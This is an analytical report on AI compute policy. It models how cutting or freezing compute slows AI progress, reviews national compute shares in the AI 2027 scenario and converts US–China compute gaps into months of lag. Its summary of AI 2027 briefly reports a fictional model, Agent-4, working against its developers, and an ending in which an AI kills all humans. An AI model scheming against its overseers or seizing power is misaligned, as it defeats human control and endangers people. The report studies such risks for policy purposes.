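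The flow method also simplifies by treating all AI development as one training run that never ends. Companies sometimes start again from scratch, and some new capabilities may require it, for example because they need a different architecture. Starting again takes far longer with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates.

The correction also affects growth stops, in the opposite direction. A company whose compute has stopped growing still trains at the same rate. Under the flow method, its effective compute at first keeps growing at the old pace, and growth slows only as the accumulated total becomes large relative to each year's addition. The hand calculation above, by contrast, removes half of the growth on the first day. A freeze shortly before a milestone may therefore cause even less delay than it did in the 2029 run.

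### A tenfold cut

The project's modellers used the flow method to estimate the effect of cutting a company's research and development compute to a tenth. The company reduces compute for experiments, automated researchers and training runs by the same proportion. The calculation excludes compute for serving customers.

In the median simulation, the cut slows progress between two milestones by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. When the modellers held the other parameters at their medians, the slowdown varied only between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI was when the cut took effect. For a cut two years before Automated Coder, the median slowdown is about five.

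These figures compare two scenarios in which compute and human labour stop growing when AI reaches the first milestone. In one of them, compute also drops to a tenth of its level on that day. The sixfold slowdown comes from adding the drop to the freeze, so the total slowdown relative to no policy is larger. If a freeze alone stretched takeoff from 1.33 years to 4, as in the 2029 run, and a cut made it six times longer again, takeoff would last 24 years. This is only an illustration, because the two results come from different versions of the model and different starting points.

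The shared freeze also explains why the result is a multiple instead of a number of years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a tenfold cut causes a lasting delay of 1.9 years, because compute keeps growing and the company regains the compute it lost. If compute can't grow, the company never regains it, and every later stage of development takes several times as long.

One outside modeller used the project's treatment of software efficiency to estimate informally how long, in calendar time, military strikes on compute would delay superintelligence. The strikes destroy 90% of the leading company's present and future compute and damage the AI supply chain. Early strikes delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years in both the United States and China. The delay shrinks towards six months as the strikes get closer to the end of the training run that would have produced superintelligence.

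### Deriving the slowdown

The simulations agree fairly well with a short formula for the slowdown N caused by dividing compute by k. The formula needs only the exponents λ and β.

Let g be the growth rate of effective compute E, and s the growth rate of software efficiency S. By the flow equation,

g = T × S / E

A cut divides T by k, so g falls by the full factor of k at once. It then partly recovers. While T stays constant, g changes according to

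dg/dt = g × (s − g)

As long as effective compute grows more slowly than software efficiency, its growth rate rises, because the company's new training uses ever better software and becomes large relative to what it had accumulated before. The growth rate settles when effective compute grows as fast as software efficiency (g = s).

Now compare the two companies at the moment each reaches the same effective compute E. Company 0 has frozen compute, and company 1 has frozen compute that is k times smaller. N is how many times faster company 0 is progressing at that point. Since E is the same for both, the flow equation gives

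N = g₀/g₁ = k × S₀/S₁

Rearranging gives S₁/S₀ = k/N. Company 1 has used less training compute to get to the same capability, so it must have better software.

The law of software progress gives a second expression for N. During takeoff, research effort depends mainly on experiment compute, so the modellers approximate it as X^λ. Company 1 has k times less experiment compute, and it is also working on harder problems because its software is more advanced:

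N = s₀/s₁ = k^λ × (S₁/S₀)^β

Substituting k/N for S₁/S₀ gives N = k^λ × (k/N)^β, and solving for N gives

N = k^((λ+β)/(1+β))

When compute is frozen and nothing else grows, s keeps falling, so g never quite reaches s. The formula still holds if g settles at a fixed multiple of s, because the multiple is the same for both companies and cancels.

The result makes sense in two extreme cases. If β is very large, software hardly improves whatever the company does. Capability then depends on training compute alone, so N equals k, and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower. If β is close to zero, software never gets harder to improve. The only lasting effect of the cut is then the loss of research effort, so N equals k^λ, and a tenfold cut makes progress about 2.5 times slower when λ is 0.4.

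With λ at 0.4 and β at 1, the top of METR's range, the exponent is 1.4/2 = 0.7, and a tenfold cut gives

N = 10^0.7 ≈ 5

At any given capability, the smaller company then has software that is twice as efficient (10/5). Its lower experiment compute makes software progress 2.5 times slower, and this slowdown doubles to five times because problems get harder as software improves. Other values of the two exponents give values of N from 2.5 to about 10.

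The formula assumes λ stays the same across a tenfold change in compute. This is a reasonable approximation during takeoff, when AI coders are plentiful and compute is the bottleneck. It is less reliable for a cut made today, when human labour still matters more. The growing importance of compute probably also explains why the simulated slowdown is larger during takeoff than two years before it.

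### How much rests on researchers' opinions

The value of λ comes from interviews and surveys in which the project asked AI researchers how much more they could achieve with more experiment compute. No company has reported how losing 90% of its compute affected its software progress, so there is little direct evidence to check the answers against. Researchers may judge the effect of modest changes in compute fairly well but misjudge a tenfold cut, which would force them to change the way they work.

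λ is one of the most important parameters for N, but the current rate of software progress contributes more to the uncertainty. The modellers take that rate to be perhaps 1 OOM a year, which matches Epoch AI's very uncertain best guess. The rate matters because of what it implies about β. If software is improving quickly for a given growth in research effort, new improvements can't be getting harder very fast. A high estimate of current progress therefore implies a low β, and a smaller slowdown from a cut.

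### Cuts while total compute keeps growing

Governments could reduce research compute without freezing the chip supply, by making companies use more of their compute for other purposes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used the latest version of its model to study a rule that takes effect when companies reach Automated Coder. Under the rule, companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The project assumed that the safety research would add as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute would.

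Most of the delay from such a rule comes at relatively low levels of capability. The project sees this as a drawback because it considers the later part of takeoff more dangerous and expects AI to be more useful for safety research by then. Starting the rule earlier delays Automated Coder more but lengthens takeoff less. With a growth stop, by contrast, the earlier freeze in the runs above produced the longer takeoff. The likely reason is that total compute keeps growing under an allocation rule. If the rule delays Automated Coder by several years, companies have far more chips when takeoff begins, and even a small share of them supports a lot of research.

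The project also modelled a rule that lets companies use only AI systems at least nine months old for their research, without restricting compute. Compared with minimum allocations, this rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Its effect is largest when takeoff is fast, because a nine-month-old system is then furthest behind the newest one.

Two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), later considered a milder reallocation in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which would cap the share of compute used for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a more durable policy.

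The size of their estimate is plausible. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, and the cap cuts that research compute 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute triples each year, its research compute returns to its old level after 1.3 years and stays about that far behind its original path. If total compute were also frozen, the formula with λ at 0.4 and β at 1 implies that, with the same cut, every later stage of development would take 2.8 times as long as under the freeze alone.

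## National compute shares in AI 2027

The AI Futures Model follows one company at a time. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), describes two fictional rivals month by month. The American company, OpenBrain, leads the Chinese company, DeepCent. The scenario reflects export controls in China's small share of the world's chips.

### The forecast behind the story

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100 chip. Dean expects the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, as chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production grows 1.65-fold. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects memory to processors.

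In AI 2027, the leading American company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year because total compute grows and the company's share of it rises, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% three years later. China's share stays at 12 to 14%, depending on the passage, but China directs far more of its compute to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. By 2027, 90% of Chinese compute goes to AGI.

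Dean also forecasts how the leading company divides its compute.

| Use | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

The company's total compute grows 60-fold over the same period, so its experiment compute grows about 500-fold. The company uses only 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, because a larger share would produce more research labour than the remaining compute could support with experiments. Dean estimates that 6% is still enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each thinking dozens of times faster than a person.

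### Where China gets its chips

In the scenario, China's compute stock doubles from 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the new chips by source in their notes.

| Source | H100e added | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million Huawei 910C chips | 800,000 | 53% |
| About 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 450,000 | 30% |
| About 1 million weaker chips, legally imported | 250,000 | 17% |

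Export controls affect Huawei's chips more than the table suggests. According to *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up essay on China, Huawei's best chips need wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Huawei can obtain only by smuggling as controls tighten. China's own manufacturer, SMIC, has lower yields and lacks the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Stricter enforcement could reduce the figures in the first two rows of the table, which make up more than 80% of the increase.

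The essay tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. If Chinese companies would pay American prices without the controls, these figures imply that American companies add 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, compared with an existing ratio of about five.

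By this arithmetic, the spending gap would leave a fourfold difference even without controls. This probably understates the controls' effect, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. Isolating that effect would require an estimate of how much Chinese companies would have spent without the controls, which the essay doesn't give.

### Concentration in one project

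*AI 2027* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares for the United States and China in a dataset of 500 systems.

AI 2027 puts more weight on the compute available to one project than on national totals. When it was written, Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026, while American chips remain divided among rival companies.

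| | National share | Leading project's share, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 15–20% |
| China | 15% | 10% |

Pooling its compute shrinks China's disadvantage from fivefold to between 1.5-fold and twofold. AI 2027 considers this estimate generous to China because it assumes that American enforcement stays poor, that China centralises almost completely while the United States barely does, and that China finishes centralising within about a year.

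The story's own numbers differ slightly. In August 2027, China has 10% of the world's compute, and DeepCent uses about three quarters of that. The rest of China's compute runs services such as social-media recommendations or is at sites without enough protection against American cyberattacks.

### The lag through the story

The essay forecasts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028 but gives no formula linking that lag to the compute ratio. The two are at least compatible, since a 1.5-fold to twofold compute gap equals four to seven months of growth at the leading company's growth rate.

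| Date | DeepCent's lag | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | China's compute is still spread among many companies |
| August 2027 | 2 months | DeepCent has been using a stolen OpenBrain model |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | OpenBrain has continued at full speed |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model |

The lag narrows in 2027 mainly because of espionage. In February, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, by copying fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. Agent-2 can triple OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress. It also helps DeepCent's engineers get their mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips working together, so within about a month they use their hardware almost as efficiently as the Americans do.

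The theft gives DeepCent a better model but no more chips. OpenBrain then improves its security, and DeepCent has to train its later models itself, with about half of OpenBrain's compute.

The lag is shorter in August 2027 than in mid-2026 but represents more progress. AI 2027 measures AI's contribution with a progress multiplier, the ratio of a company's algorithmic progress to what it would achieve without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5 in early 2026, so six months of lag then equals about nine months of unaided progress. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of lag equals roughly two to four years of unaided progress.

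### How compute becomes research speed

After AI takes over the research, both projects have abundant labour, and compute for experiments becomes the main constraint. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold, because the copies have to wait for experiments.

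AI 2027 uses a similar calculation to argue that Chinese talent cannot make up for missing chips. In its takeoff forecast, a research workforce 1,000 times as large, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a twofold to fourfold advantage in human talent would barely matter. Its other reasons are that algorithmic secrets leak quickly between countries and that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

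The conclusion doesn't follow from the 25-fold figure alone. If research speed were a fixed power of talent, that figure would imply an exponent of 0.47, and four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast. The effect should be smaller, because part of the 25-fold gain comes from better researchers rather than more of them. In the group's later model, having 100 times as many human coders only doubles research effort, so having four times as many would raise it by about 23%.

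The story may also overstate how much compute matters. In August 2027, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. By the later model's estimate, ten times the experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, so half the compute would leave DeepCent at about 76% of OpenBrain's pace. The rest of the gap would have to come from its weaker AI, which has a multiplier of 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25.

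### Pooling American compute

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. Their memo leaks to the press in October, and the story splits into two endings based on whether a committee of company leaders and officials decides to keep using Agent-4. Both endings start from the same compute shares, so the shares don't determine the committee's choice, but they do affect how much the United States loses by slowing down.

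In the slowdown ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, whose multiplier has reached 70, trains a more transparent model with a multiplier of 20, and loses its lead as a result. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The United States has about 70% of world compute, but the other 20 percentage points are in small clusters, critical services or places that are hard to secure.

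By February 2028, OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 compared with DeepCent's 150. This recovery depends almost as much on sabotage as on pooling compute. By the later model's estimate, a fivefold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for OpenBrain's original twofold advantage. American cyberattacks and the precautions against them also slow DeepCent by 40%, which gives OpenBrain a relative advantage of up to 1.7-fold.

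The renewed lead helps the United States get favourable terms in a July 2028 treaty. Under the treaty, both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI systems.

In the race ending, there is no pooling of compute. By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees. They are unwilling to negotiate because of the same compute lead that gives the US room to pause in the other ending. OpenBrain's AI eventually kills all humans with a biological weapon.

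AI 2027 doesn't recommend either course. It presents the slowdown ending as the most plausible way for humans to keep control from the same starting point.

### Calculation and invention

The figures in *AI 2027* differ greatly in how much calculation lies behind them.

| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| World stock of 100 million H100e | Calculation from trends in chip efficiency, packaging and memory |
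| Shares of countries and companies | Estimates from reported spending, extended to 2027 by judgement |
| Division of compute within a company | Dean's best guess, which he labels exploratory |
| Number and speed of AI researchers | Calculation for a chip and models that did not yet exist |
| 25-fold speed from 1,000 times the talent | Takeoff forecast, which the authors call highly uncertain |
| Lags, theft, pooling and treaty | Narrative choices |

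Dean considers the first two rows relatively independent of the story, but his figures for the later rows assume the story's rapid progress in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the narrative was the authors' best guess, at each point, of what would most likely happen next. A chain of such guesses can help readers explore how events might interact, but it is not independent evidence that a given compute share produces a given lag.

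### The shares in 2026

Estimates for the end of 2025 support most of the forecast, with China the main exception. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million H100e, compared with Dean's 18 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100e at about a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Five American companies together own over 70%, so the assumed American share of 75% looks reasonable.

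American compute is also concentrating roughly as Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 8 to 11% of the world total, compared with Dean's forecast of about 9% for the leading company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be growing faster than the industry as a whole, even though the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users that year, rather than the 30% Dean had forecast, which left a smaller share for research than he expected.

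China's share of world AI compute looks much smaller than AI 2027 assumed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's position in AI, uses Epoch AI's data to put China's share at about 11% measured by electrical power, but only about 5% in H100e. The figures differ because Chinese chips need more power for the same amount of calculation. Dean's forecast is in H100e, so 5% is the figure to compare with it.

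Epoch AI's figure differs from Dean's 14% partly because it covers only chips that Chinese organisations own. Dean counted all the chips they use, including half of those in the "rest of the world", many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. His estimate that China's four largest technology companies owned a 9% share is a closer comparison.

If China had 5% of world compute and pooled two thirds of it, as the essay assumes, its national project would have 3.3%. An American leader with 15 to 20% would then have about five times as much compute as China's project, instead of the 1.5 to 2 times in the scenario.

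There was also little sign of a national AGI project by spring 2026. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy, not to build AGI. In the scenario, China's leaders change course only in mid-2026, so this testimony does not refute the forecast, but the priorities Chan describes differ from those the scenario requires. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that export controls are pushing China's new five-year plan towards getting more output from existing compute. This would offset some of the shortage without a single national project.

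### What the authors have revised

According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project now expects China's share of world compute, measured by power, to rise to about 15% by 2031. The group's forthcoming work also projects slower growth in global compute than the 2025 forecast, which reached 435 gigawatts by 2030. The main reason for the slower growth is a shortage of the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips.

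*Why America Wins* had already said that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, so its conclusion depended on timing. It said that with mediocre enforcement China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, while strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s.

*AI 2027* has AI automate coding in March 2027, but the team's median forecasts for Automated Coder have since moved to as late as 2030. The essay forecast that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink almost to zero by 2030 unless the United States enforced its controls better.

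## Translating a national compute deficit into months of lag

*AI 2027* puts DeepCent up to six months behind without deriving that figure from China's share of compute. A modeller can calculate a lag from the size of the compute gap, but a tenfold gap can mean a lag of six to 20 months, depending on how much the follower learns from the leader.

### A follower that does its own research

Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower always has a tenth as much. This growth rate is realistic. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, gives 4.2-fold a year for the largest training runs since 2018. At fourfold growth, compute rises tenfold in 1.66 years, so the follower has what the leader had 20 months ago. In general,

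lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth factor of compute)

If the follower gets no software from the leader, its software is also 20 months behind. It has had the same experiment budgets as the leader, each 20 months later, and under the law of software progress the same budgets produce the same improvements. The lag therefore doesn't depend on the returns to software research (r).

The algebra leads to the same result. In steady growth, software efficiency is proportional to experiment compute raised to the power r. A follower with k times less compute has software that is k^r times less efficient, and k^(1+r) times less effective compute. But r also speeds up the leader, whose effective compute grows at (1+r) times the growth rate of compute, g. Dividing the gap by the speed gives

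lag = (1+r) × log k / ((1+r) × g) = log k / g

If software improves threefold a year while compute grows fourfold, r is 0.79, and the tenfold gap in compute becomes a 62-fold gap in effective compute. The leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so it still takes 20 months to grow 62-fold.

The result still holds when AI does part of the research, because the follower's AI researchers run on its own delayed compute, but it fails for human researchers. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, and a follower with as many good researchers as the leader would be less than 20 months behind. The result also requires the gap to have lasted for some time, because just after a sudden tenfold cut the follower still has up-to-date software and is only about 11 months behind.

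Faster progress by the leader does not shorten this lag. In the AI Futures Model's unrestricted run, takeoff lasts 16 months, so the leader would finish takeoff before a follower 20 months behind started.

### A follower that shares the leader's software

If the follower can use every new algorithm as soon as the leader does, only hardware separates them. Their effective compute then differs by a factor of ten, while the leader's still grows 12-fold a year:

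lag in years = log(compute gap) / (log(growth of compute) + log(growth of software))

This gives a lag of 11 months for a tenfold gap. The table shows the results of both formulas for other gaps, assuming compute grows fourfold and software threefold a year.

| Compute gap | Lag with no sharing | Lag with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5-fold | 14 months | 8 months |
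| 10-fold | 20 months | 11 months |
| 25-fold | 28 months | 16 months |
| 50-fold | 34 months | 19 months |

The rate of software progress affects the lag only if the follower shares in that progress. If software improved tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of 7.5 months with full sharing and 20 months with none. Slower growth in compute lengthens both lags. If longer lead times for data centres and chip factories slowed that growth to 2.3-fold a year, the same gap would mean 14 months with sharing and 33 without.

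### A follower that learns gradually

Most followers get some of the leader's knowledge, after a delay. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, represents this with an equation for the follower's capability, F_B:

change in F_B per month = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability. Capability runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute and capability grow. The second term is diffusion, the transfer of knowledge from the leader. Gan sets δ at 0.106, so diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

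Because diffusion depends on the size of the gap, it fades as the follower approaches. If the leader halts, the follower covers the first part of the distance quickly and the last part slowly, mostly through its own research. With own research at a constant speed a and an initial gap G, catching up takes

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, then solves for the mix of research and diffusion that fits both figures. In that mix, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

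That percentage depends on two inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement rather than measuring them. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The example gave the lag as four to eight months. In the constant-speed version of the equation, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of initial progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

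Gan also varies the mix for a follower that starts six months behind. The first column below shows how much of the leader's compute would produce the follower's research speed.

| Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months |
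| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

If a follower six months behind has the same compute as the leader and there is no diffusion, it reaches the leader's current level in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress.

The 50% row agrees with the formula for a follower that does its own research. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, so a follower with half the leader's compute and no outside help stays exactly six months behind. By the same formula, a follower with 1.7% of the leader's compute would be almost three years behind. In Gan's main case, diffusion keeps it within six months of the leader.

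Under the equation, if the leader moves at a constant speed and the follower's own research runs at a fraction s of that speed, the lag settles at (1 − s)/δ months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has an s of 0.32 and a lag of 6.4 months, while even a follower with no compute would be 9.4 months behind.

That last figure can't be right. Diffusion in Gan's model needs no chips, but a real company needs compute to train a model on borrowed ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition with China, notes that even copying from American models takes a minimum amount of compute. The 6.4-month estimate is therefore probably too low for a follower that has to train its own models.

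### Lags in practice

Epoch AI measures China's lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts the time since an American model first beat that score by more than one point. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

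Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), while the leading American ones are closed. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough guide to how far China is behind. Epoch AI found that this gap averaged four months, or eight index points, between January and May 2026. It also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would equal seven months of lag, not four. The frontier may have advanced unusually fast in early 2026, so that each month of lag covered more points.

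The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. AISI used two kinds of test in 2026:

- **Short tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older.
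- **A simulated attack on a company network.** The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not itself been at the frontier.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations, and it warns against applying the results to other skills. Its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

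These lags are much shorter than the formulas predict from training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, about seven months after the American frontier passed its score on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. Under the formulas, this 16-fold gap implies a lag of 24 months without sharing and 13 months with full sharing.

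### Why followers are closer than the formulas predict

The no-sharing formula describes Chinese companies poorly because they can use published research. But that research can't reduce the lag below 13 months in the Kimi example, since the 13-month figure already assumes full sharing. To cut the lag to seven months, a follower needs a substitute for compute as well as for ideas.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten a follower's lag. The leader has already used the compute needed to find good answers, and the follower only has to imitate them. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that lets companies avoid building their own data pipelines. Anthropic does not estimate how many months distillation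 saves.

China also has more compute than its own factories supply. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, Epoch AI, 2025). Smugglers brought in tens of thousands of more powerful chips. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips that American companies are barred from selling to China.

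Extra chips narrow the national gap. But the Kimi result compares the compute of individual training runs, so extra chips would explain it only if Epoch AI had underestimated how much compute Moonshot used.

Concentration of compute is only a partial explanation. A country with few chips could keep up by giving most of them to one developer, as China does in *AI 2027*, but Blablová and Rahman describe China's compute as fragmented among dozens of developers. There is some concentration within companies. Final training runs took 12 to 23% of research and development spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. That difference offsets at most a 2.4-fold gap in total research compute, and it leaves a smaller share for experiments.

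Part of the apparent closeness may come from the choice of benchmarks. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared models on the 35 benchmarks for which the company had published results. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. AISI and its American counterpart then tested the model's ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. A distilled model might do well on familiar kinds of problems but fail on harder ones that those answers did not cover.

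Comparing release dates can also understate the lag. If American companies hold back their strongest models for months, or give them only to selected partners as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the lag between the two countries' best systems is longer than the lag between their public ones.

The evidence is strongest for sharing and copying. The lag AISI reported in hacking skills shrank between 2025 and 2026, while the chip gap appeared to widen, according to Anthropic. If compute alone determined the lag, it should have grown too.

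### What stricter controls might add

Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To do so, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling, close China's access to foreign data centres, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and prevent distillation. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, China stays a few months behind. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at either lag.

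It does cite a study estimating that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The table converts this ratio into months. It does the same for McGuire's estimates of how much more computing power Nvidia produces than Huawei.

| Estimate | Compute ratio | Lag with no sharing | Lag with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited by Anthropic, stricter controls | 11 | 21 months | 12 months |
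| McGuire, chip output in 2026 | 25 | 28 months | 16 months |
| McGuire, chip output in 2027 | 50 | 34 months | 19 months |

An 11-fold ratio fits Anthropic's range well. But Epoch AI's ownership data for 2025 already imply a ratio of about 14, before counting rented chips, and the observed lag is much shorter than 12 months. Most of the increase in lag that Anthropic expects would therefore have to come from stopping the flow of knowledge. Anthropic's own argument that algorithmic advances come from experiments, and therefore from compute, supports this conclusion, because the no-sharing formula rests on the same reasoning and applies only if followers can't copy.

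Diffusion also plays the larger role in Gan's simulations, which measure how much longer a follower would need to catch a halted leader, relative to a baseline of 12 months.

| Restriction on the follower | Added time to catch up |
|---|---|
| Growth of research capacity halved | 1.3 months |
| Own research speed cut by 25% | 1.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 2.9 months |

Since research speed in the model varies with the square root of compute, the 25% cut in speed means losing about 44% of the follower's compute. Gan's calibration makes it likely from the start that diffusion will matter more. The model also doesn't account for how difficult or costly each restriction would be.

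McGuire forecasts Huawei's chip production but doesn't convert it into a lag. In his high estimate, Huawei produces 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His median estimate falls from under 3% in 2026 to 1% in 2027. These percentages compare annual output, so they exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already have. They also exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design. The lags in the table's last two rows would apply only if China had to rely on Huawei for years.

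He also estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would let China acquire computing power it would otherwise not reach until 2028 or 2029, a boost of at least two to three years. The H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's output, on top of the 4% from Huawei, roughly tripling China's new compute. The effect on models would be smaller. If the increase lasted, it would shorten their lag by about 10 months without sharing and 6 months with it. Existing stocks and rented chips would reduce both figures.

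Blablová and Rahman expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, but they do not convert this into months. They and McGuire disagree about the trend in chip quality. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Chinese chip rose from about a tenth of the speed of its Western rival in 2018 to a third in 2025. McGuire, using a different measure, puts the gap at fivefold and expects it to reach 17-fold in 2027. He could draw on Huawei's own plans, which the company published two months after Blablová and Rahman's article. Those plans show Huawei's 2026 chips performing worse than its best existing chip.

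Several of these authors have a stake in the policy. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies whose models are far cheaper to use. In AISI's simulated attack, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. McGuire was writing against the H200 exports. Rahman now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to developing more advanced AI. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us" and lobbied President Trump to allow sales, warning that the company stood to lose $5.5 billion.

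### Export rules in November 2026

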